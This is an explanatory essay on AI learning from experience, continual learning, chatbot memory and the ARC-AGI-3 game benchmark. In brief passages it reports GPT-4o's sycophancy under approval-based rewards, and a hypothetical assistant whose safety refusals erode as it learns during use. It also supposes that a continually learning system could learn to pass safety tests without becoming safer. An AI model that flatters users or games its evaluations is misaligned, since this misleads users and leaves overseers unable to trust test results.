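David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that an AI system learns only in a limited way from human text and ratings. They want agents to learn mainly from experience, which they define as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. For example, an agent gains experience when it suggests a cake recipe and finds out how the cake tasted, whereas a model that reads a million recipes has human data about cooking.

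Silver and Sutton accept that people can be part of the environment. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its effects. For example, a cook prejudges a cake recipe by approving it after only reading it. If someone eats the cake and says it was tasty, that is what Silver and Sutton call a *grounded* reward, because it measures a consequence of the action.

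Silver and Sutton think prejudgement puts a ceiling on performance, because a system can't discover a better strategy that its raters don't appreciate. An agent trained on human reasoning 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newton's terms, and it would have needed experiments to get further. They cite AlphaZero as an example of what experience can add. The program learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

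This argument is stronger against training by imitation than against training on ratings. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, just as a reader can recognise a great novel without being able to write one. Ratings therefore limit a model to what its raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. Silver and Sutton are right that this is still a limit when nobody can judge an idea without trying it, as with a new drug.

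Grounded rewards also have problems. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects something very similar. The signal comes from the user who received the answer, not an expert judging on the user's behalf, yet OpenAI thinks it probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users can report at once that advice was pleasant to read, but may take months to find out whether it was good. Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this problem. They propose that a system should combine several signals and change the combination when users are dissatisfied, and they accept that this doesn't guarantee the right goals. With GPT-4o, though, users' immediate satisfaction was part of the problem.

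A related dispute is about what anyone can learn from text. Critics say that a language model learns only which things tend to occur together (correlations), not what causes what. In hospital records, for example, patients who take a certain drug may die more often than others even though the drug helps, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. Finding out what the drug does usually requires an *intervention*, such as giving it to patients chosen at random.

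Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reply that all intelligence, human or artificial, "must extract structure from correlational data". If so, learning from correlations can't disqualify chatbots from counting as intelligent without disqualifying people too. The statistician Andrew Gelman questions the claim in a blog post, *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial…”*. He thinks it can make sense to regard chatbots as having human-level intelligence, as the article does, but he considers it a big problem when people credit chatbots with understanding that they don't have.

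Gelman's review essay *Causality and Statistical Learning* helps explain why the claim about correlational data is controversial. Gelman writes that descriptive questions are uncontroversial from a statistical point of view, and that everything gets harder when researchers ask "what if" and "why". He ranks scholars by how willing they are to draw causal conclusions. Cognitive scientists are the most willing, because they think people can work out causal structure from observation alone. Some economists are the least willing, because they think even an experiment needs a substantive theory behind it. The claim would seem natural to the cognitive scientists but much too simple to these economists.

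Research on children supports both sides. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, observes that we seem to get only light on the retina and disturbances of air in the ears from the world, yet children come to know about people and things. That fits the idea that every mind has to find structure in raw data. But Gopnik also thinks babies learn like scientists, by running experiments, according to the introduction reproduced in New Savanna's *Alison Gopnik, a conversation with Tyler Cowen* (2026). A baby who drops a spoon again and again is intervening and seeing what her own action causes, so her data are not merely correlational.

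Felin and Holweg (2024) centre their argument on this difference. They describe AI as largely backward-looking and imitative, and argue that people use causal theories to intervene in the world and generate new data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. The first people to build a powered aeroplane had no successful one to imitate, so they had to test their ideas.

One answer to the objection that text can't teach causes is that text includes reports of experiments, such as drug trials, and explanations of their results, as well as records of which things occur together. A model can learn from these reports that a drug works, as a medical student does from a textbook. It then relies on other people's interventions, as most people do for most of what they know about science. This weakens the objection, but it does not show that a model could design a good experiment of its own.

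Another answer, from a commenter on *Are LLMs on the path to AGI*, is to let the model act and train it to predict the results. The data then include the effects of the model's own actions. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way. When a model changes a line of code and finds that the program now runs, it has intervened and observed the result.

The kind of reward determines which effects the model learns about. Suppose a model recommends a drug and a doctor rates the recommendation. The model's answer causes the rating, so training can teach it which recommendations doctors approve of. To learn from its own experience whether the drug works, it would need feedback on what happened to the patient.

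## Does a chatbot keep learning once people are using it?

Developers normally finish training a version of a chatbot before they release it. The chatbot may still seem to learn afterwards, because its answers can change in four ways:

- *In-context learning*: examples or information in the input change the model's behaviour, while its weights stay the same.
- *Memory*: the software around the model saves notes and adds them to the input of later conversations.
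- *Retraining*: the developer collects users' conversations and uses them to train a later version.
- *Weight updates during use*: the model's own weights change as people talk to it.

*Continual learning* means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from new experience without losing what was learned before. Researchers have mostly tried to achieve it by updating a model's weights, though some now count written notes as a form of continual learning too.

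### A rule taught by three examples

Suppose a user invents a code that moves a word's first letter to the end and adds "o". Without explaining the rule, the user shows the chatbot that "lamp" becomes "amplo", "desk" becomes "eskdo" and "fork" becomes "orkfo", then asks for the code word for "milk", which is "ilkmo".

The probability that a language model gives to an answer y depends on the question x and on the model's weights, written θ. Without the examples, the probability is

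p(y | x, θ).

With the examples in the input, it is

p(y | examples, x, θ).

The probability of "ilkmo" might rise from 0.001 to 0.9, although θ is the same in both formulas. The examples raise it through *attention*, the part of the network that lets earlier text influence how the model processes later text. If the user opens a new conversation and asks the question without the examples, the probability is 0.001 again.

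A weight update works differently. The computer measures the loss L on the three examples, as it does in training, and then changes the weights:

θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ).

Here ∇L(θ) lists how the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough steps, p(y | x, θ_new) might be 0.7 in every later conversation, even with no examples in the input. But the model uses the same weights for all its other answers, so it might now reply "ilkmo" when someone asks for the French word for milk. It might also have memorised the three code words without learning the rule.

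Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the two processes in-context learning and in-weight learning. They cite research suggesting that in-context learning generalises better from a few examples. Software can make in-context learning last by saving the rule as a one-sentence note and adding it to each new conversation. The probability then becomes p(y | note, x, θ), with the original weights unchanged.

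A frozen chatbot is in some ways like H.M., the patient with amnesia, who could adapt to new rules but soon forgot them. Some of his learning lasted, though, while a frozen model's weights don't change at all. Within a conversation, the chatbot has an advantage over him because it can use everything in the transcript that fits in its input. In-context learning therefore satisfies a definition that requires only adaptation to a new situation, but not one that requires a lasting change in the learner, such as the new habits that Pintner described.

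### What ChatGPT and Claude do

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights of an existing model. Each model ID, the name a programmer uses to request a model, refers to one fixed version, and an updated model gets a new ID. Behaviour can still shift slightly because Anthropic sometimes changes the software that runs the model, such as its safety classifiers. Some older models have a short name that always leads to their latest version, so a program using it may start getting a different model.

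OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes several versions of ChatGPT's memory. In 2024 ChatGPT saved a note mainly when a user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that collects useful details from past chats. A new version in 2026 also revises old details, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that, depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

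Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own measurements of ChatGPT's memory. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over long periods from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains, but ChatGPT is still far from perfect at using what people have told it.

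Claude's memory is a list of short files, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Users can read, edit or delete each file. If a user corrects their company's old name in one file, Claude will use the right name in every later conversation. Claude can also search past chats by *retrieval*, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Retrieval software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

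Users' conversations can also affect the weights of later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. A user can withdraw permission later, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that their data will remain in models already trained and in training that has already started. Deleting a memory file removes a note but doesn't change what a model has learned in training.

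Neither company describes updating a model's weights while someone chats with it. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reported that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. ChatGPT therefore learns from its users over successive versions, but the weights of any one version don't change as people use it.

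### Why lasting learning is hard

The main technical obstacle to updating weights is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks when a model trains on new ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, describe the goal of continual learning as finding weights that keep the total loss low over a whole sequence of tasks:

minimise L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_T(θ),

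where L₁ is the loss on the first task and L_T the loss on the last. If all the data were available together, this would be ordinary training. In continual learning the tasks arrive one at a time, so an update that lowers the newest loss may raise the earlier ones.

Researchers have three main ways to limit this forgetting. If a model trained on French then has to learn the invented code, *rehearsal* mixes some French examples into the new training data. *Regularisation* penalises changes to the weights that matter most for French. An *architecture-based* method adds a new component for the code and freezes the original weights. Each has drawbacks, though. For example, rehearsal requires the developer to keep old data, which may be private, and separate components make it harder for the model to apply what it learned on one task to another.

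These methods all change or add to the model between tasks. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats this classical approach as one of a broader range of methods, and sorts newer ones by when, where and how the update happens. This classification lets researchers ask whether a written note can do the same job as a weight update.

### Comparing eight methods

Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared both kinds of update in July 2026. They define continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. In their procedure, a system goes through a series of stages, each with its own training data D. If s is the system's whole state, including its weights and any notes, then after stage k

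s_k = U(s_{k−1}, D_k).

U is the update method. It may change weights, rewrite instructions, store something in memory or do nothing. The researchers tested eight methods, nearly always on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights.

| Family | Methods | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | GEPA, ACE | Written instructions, or a playbook of advice, in the model's input |
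| Supervised | SFT, SDFT | All the weights, using example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, using scores for the model's own attempts |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small added component, or a few weights for the length of one input |

Unlike ordinary supervised training (SFT), SDFT also pulls the model towards the answers of its own earlier version. This is meant to prevent forgetting.

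After each training stage, the researchers tested the system on the tasks from every stage. *Backward transfer* is the average change in score on earlier tasks, from just after training on each one to the end. A system that scored 60% on a task after learning it and 45% at the end has a backward transfer of −15 points on that task. *Forward transfer* is the improvement over the original model on a task the system has not yet trained on.

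In the first experiment, the model trained on three unrelated subjects in order: 500 examples of using software tools, 500 financial questions, and 500 biology questions. GEPA's rewritten instructions raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. The compression methods forgot less than the prompt-based ones but learned little.

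In the second experiment, the researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed, and trained the model on 500 of them at each of three stages. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a similar loss on the unchanged ones.

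Much of this apparent damage came from the data and the scoring. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so there was no new fact to learn, and the scoring could mark a partly correct answer as completely wrong. When Harrington and colleagues removed such edits and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, with SDPO starting at 0.17. On the cleaned test, reinforcement learning still updates facts slightly better, but most of the evidence that the other weight updates corrupt unrelated knowledge disappears.

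The third experiment required the model to find a weak pattern that lasted for years. It read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. On future years, SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%, while GRPO and both prompt-based methods got worse. GRPO probably got worse because share prices are so noisy that it often received a reward for a bad prediction. The SDFT result is less certain than it looks because each year had only 50 test reports, so the difference between 50% and 62% in a single year is six reports. The last averages also cover few years.

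In the last experiment, the model's actions changed the environment. An agent had to carry out linked steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to an email. An ACE playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one step before supervised training on a stronger agent's successful runs. After this training, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. Because the two methods used different models, this experiment doesn't show which is better. Qwen3-8B was learning from another agent's experience rather than its own.

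No method did well in all four settings. Harrington and colleagues conclude that continual learning is not a single capability and that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. A method that preserves old knowledge is useful when a weak pattern persists, but it can also fail to replace an outdated fact. The results come mainly from one small model running without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers say the methods might compare differently on larger models. The results are therefore better evidence that the kind of change matters than that a particular method is the right choice for a leading chatbot.

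This affects the second step in the argument for chatbot intelligence, the claim that a chatbot learns from data and adapts to its environment. A system could adapt well to a new subject but badly to a changed fact, so evidence that it adapts to one kind of change does not show that it adapts in general.

### Keeping up with changing facts

In-context learning can also fail when the model has all the information it needs. In March 2026, *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) tested this with a benchmark called OAKS. The model receives a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens (the small pieces into which a language model divides text). After every chunk, it answers the same questions using everything it has received so far. For example, the right answer to "Where is this character?" changes each time the character moves.

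One part of the benchmark uses artificial stories, with about 1,200 questions. The other uses 39 novels, with 870 multiple-choice questions. People familiar with the novels checked the answers to these chunk by chunk. In both parts, the correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. The score is the share of moments at which the model's answer is correct for that point in the story.

Fourteen models averaged 39.4% accuracy on the artificial stories and 57.5% on the novels. The best scores were 66.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on the stories and 76.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the novels. Questions whose answers changed often were harder. On the stories, average accuracy was 42.2% when answers changed rarely and 33.3% when they changed often. Some models changed their answers when nothing relevant had happened, while others kept an old answer after the facts had changed.

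Allowing Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason before answering raised its accuracy on the stories from 42.9% to 60.3%. Retrieval, which gave the model only the passages that seemed most relevant, raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 24.7% to 32.4%, but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 66.3% to 51.3%. A question about how many times something has happened may depend on many passages, and retrieval can miss some of them.

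These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The benchmark does show that a model can fail to use a new fact even when it is in the input. Saved memories can have the same problem, since they are also text in the input.

### Are notes and long inputs enough?

Notes have practical advantages over weight updates. A note needs only one example and doesn't disturb the model's other abilities, and a user can read and correct it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if retrieval finds a harmful document, someone can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. There is little reason to change billions of weights to remember that a user is vegetarian or that a deadline has moved.

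Dorovatas and colleagues argue that notes cannot fully replace learning. Longer inputs take more computation and tend to reduce performance. A store of notes must either keep growing or be compressed, which may discard something important. They also think a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its data or in what users need.

A defender of notes can answer that the dictionary comparison underestimates current models, which can read a long document in seconds and, with good instructions, may perform a task they could not do before. The disagreement depends on how much of a new skill someone can put into words and how well a frozen model can follow them. The rule for the invented code fits easily in a sentence, but an experienced editor might not be able to convey her judgement even in a thousand pages of advice.

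*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues) provides some evidence that weights matter for skills. It reports that improving a model's prompt while its weights stay fixed is quick and takes few resources, but typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights. The paper's own method updates both. The prompt captures details of the task, so the weights can change more slowly. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the training samples used by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached a higher final level of performance. It also kept the model closer to its original behaviour, which reduced forgetting. When the tasks changed during training, the combined method kept learning each new task, while reinforcement learning alone stalled.

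Dorovatas and colleagues also want to combine the two. They propose a system that would quickly store new experiences in a long-term memory outside the main model and occasionally train the model on them. They compare this to the brain, where the hippocampus records experiences rapidly and the cortex absorbs them more slowly. H.M.'s amnesia after losing much of his hippocampus is consistent with this account of memory. The proposal is a research plan, and they acknowledge that building such a system remains largely an open problem.

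The evidence so far supports using notes for facts and preferences. For skills that need a lot of practice, it supports updating the model's weights, perhaps together with using notes. This could change if models get better at learning from their input.

The definition of intelligence as learning and adapting doesn't specify where the learning has to be stored. If a model's notes count as part of the system, the system can learn something on Monday and use it on Friday. The model alone cannot, and an assessment that counts only the model may give it no credit, as when GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Under Chollet's formula, a chatbot without memory that needs the same three examples in every conversation keeps adding to its experience without gaining a lasting skill.

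### What a test at release can show

When a developer or a government institute tests a frozen model before release, it tests the same weights that people will use, so the results stay relevant until the developer releases a new version. If the weights change during use, people will later receive answers from updated weights that the test did not cover.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. At release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. Users sometimes object, many for good reasons, such as testing the security of their own systems. If CodeBot's weights change to satisfy users, it may gradually refuse less often, without anyone intending this or attacking it. It may also learn about security flaws from conversations with legitimate researchers. After six months, the earlier tests of its refusals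 and abilities would both be inaccurate.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which rewarded users' approval, makes the example plausible. OpenAI could go back to the previous version, but a model that changed after every conversation would have no obvious version to restore unless its developer regularly saved copies.

Developers can test the model repeatedly, but a system that learns from every interaction may also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. The initiative suggests other measures, including limiting how much a model may change before it must be retested, and keeping detailed records of what it has learned. Developers might also separate the parts that control safe behaviour from the parts that learn, or monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals. None of these methods is fully developed. Limiting change, for example, requires a good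 way to measure it, since a small change in weights could have a large effect on one dangerous ability.

Even a frozen model can behave differently in use than it did in a test. A tester may start with an empty memory, while a user's chatbot has months of notes, so its answers to the user come from p(y | notes, x, θ₀). The software surrounding the model, called the harness, also affects results, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems must learn unfamiliar games. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, notes and harness.

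Wang's dynamic testing of intelligence measures how much a score rises over time. A tester could apply it to a chatbot whose weights are frozen, either within one conversation or across several with memory turned on. Within one conversation, the test would measure in-context learning. Across several, the result would also depend on how well the software saves and finds notes. Neither result would show that the model's weights had changed. If a model does update its weights, the tester would need new problems each time, because the first test would also be practice for the second.

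The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because the Act says "may", a frozen chatbot can still be an AI system under it. Kaplan and Haenlein, by contrast, made learning from data and flexible adaptation part of their definition of AI. The difference is reasonable given the Act's purpose, because a frozen system that screens job applications can still treat people unfairly, and a law limited to systems that keep learning would not cover it.

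## What happened when AI systems had to learn unfamiliar games?

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The first two versions are grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves a player needs to work out and finish each game. The leading AI models scored under 1% when the test was released and nearly 100% by that autumn. Their weights do not change during a game, so they can learn about it only from their input, which includes the moves so far and any notes or reasoning the surrounding software has kept.

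### Two sets of grid puzzles

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People do this easily. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

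Language models' scores on the test took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the games. By November 2026, the leading models scored above 90% on both sets of puzzles.

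A grid puzzle gives the test-taker all the relevant information at the start. In most real situations people have to find it themselves, so ARC Prize turned to games to test that ability.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test AI companies' models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 on its own servers for a contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

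The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. An AI model gets a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

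In the public game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. A player who tries the keys finds that one rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player then has to realise that the aim is to copy the target, which means turning the container the right way before dipping it. Of the 11 people who tried cd82, two never got past the second level, but eight of the other nine finished all six levels. The hard part therefore seems to be working out what the game is about.

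### What the human testers could do

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, all for the first time, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. These figures may understate people's ability, because many gave up early. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20.

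### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI system scores 100% on the level if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 4% if it takes 50. ARC Prize stops the run at five times the baseline to save money. An AI system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level, which keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

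The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An AI system that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2) / 21, or about 14%. One that finishes all six levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The score for a game can't exceed 100%, and the final score is the average over all the games.

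The formula squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. Trial and error had been a problem in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a preliminary contest with a few early games. The winner was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried them more often. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions. For the final test, ARC Prize also checked that random play could not beat any level after the first within a million steps.

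The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human baseline was at first the second-best of about ten players. That was a demanding standard for a test advertised as easy for ordinary people. In April, soon after the release, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, partly because one lucky run could set the old baseline. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

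Even the new baseline is better than average human performance, because the median includes only people who completed the level. On a hard level, that may be three people out of ten. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which very few people would manage.

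### How models failed in the spring

At the release in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.37%. With the new baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Models with scores this low had completed a few early levels inefficiently, so their ranking meant little.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. ARC Prize's staff wrote down the right strategy for each public game, used AI programming tools to compare it with the reasoning in 160 recorded runs, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

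The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target picture, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding an area with colour. In ls20, the player has to change a symbol until it matches a target. GPT-5.5 played it as though it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that ls20 didn't have.

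The third failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept relying on the same theory and never recovered.

The two models also went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5's reasoning often included the right idea among many others, but the model didn't act on it. This comparison is less reliable than the scores because the standard setup did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize had to get it from a separate run with a different setup.

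### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly from July. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores from ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra and from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the year's contest results. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard harness is the same for every model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard harness | Highest score |
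|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. For example, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. In May, Opus 4.7 had recognised the mirrored movement in a game called ar25 but then invented rules about punching holes.

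ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar behaviour in more detail. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In s5i5, which involves coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote its plan as an ordered list of mechanisms to extend or shorten. In another game it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. These notes contain a set of rules that connects each action with the goal, which the models in May had lacked.

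With the better of its two harnesses and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's staff found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than people do.

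Not every developer's models improved this much. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

### One model with two scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). The same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. Both tests used the same games and model weights, but they differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could use.

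With the standard harness, a model's reply on each turn contains its move and any notes for later turns. The notes carry over, but the private reasoning behind them does not. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the features the model's developer built for long tasks. It keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and when the conversation gets too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

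ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a minimal harness. Before the release, it worked with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a harness designed for particular games does not help with unfamiliar ones, and that a high score with one partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. As a result, ARC Prize accepts whatever a company builds into a model that it sells to everyone but does not add help of its own, as its president, Gregory Kamradt, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

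In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again on each turn. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

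ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to compare companies fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

OpenAI has the better argument about what the model can do. The Duke researchers built their harness with particular games in mind, but keeping a model's reasoning is a general setting that adds no knowledge of the games. The human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score still measures how well a model decides what to write down when it will have only its notes later. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did, while with the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

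The choice also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher when each company's own features are available. Someone choosing a model for long tasks would probably care more about the second comparison, since customers can use those features too.

A more elaborate harness can make an even larger difference. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. A combination of two Claude models reached 99%. Part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games with a different model or setting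 and keeping the better result, which the official test doesn't allow.

### What the action count leaves out

ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, tool use or retries inside the model. This makes it possible to compare people with machines, since nobody can count the steps in a person's thoughts. But a model can do a huge amount of work between moves. In an additional test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. A model with such a program can try out many plans without making a move. The human testers had no computer to program and no notepad.

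The action count also leaves out cost. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. By cost, the model was far less efficient than people, although its price per game may fall much faster than theirs.

The largest omission is earlier learning. Chollet's formula divides by both a system's built-in knowledge and its experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience gained during play. The test uses new games based on ideas that everyone has, such as objects and gravity, to try to make earlier knowledge irrelevant, but training can still affect the result. GPT-5.5, for example, played one game worse because its training led it to mistake the game for Breakout. A model that had practised on many games with hidden rules could need few actions in the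 test because of that practice, like the system that had already played a thousand card games.

### Had the models practised on similar games?

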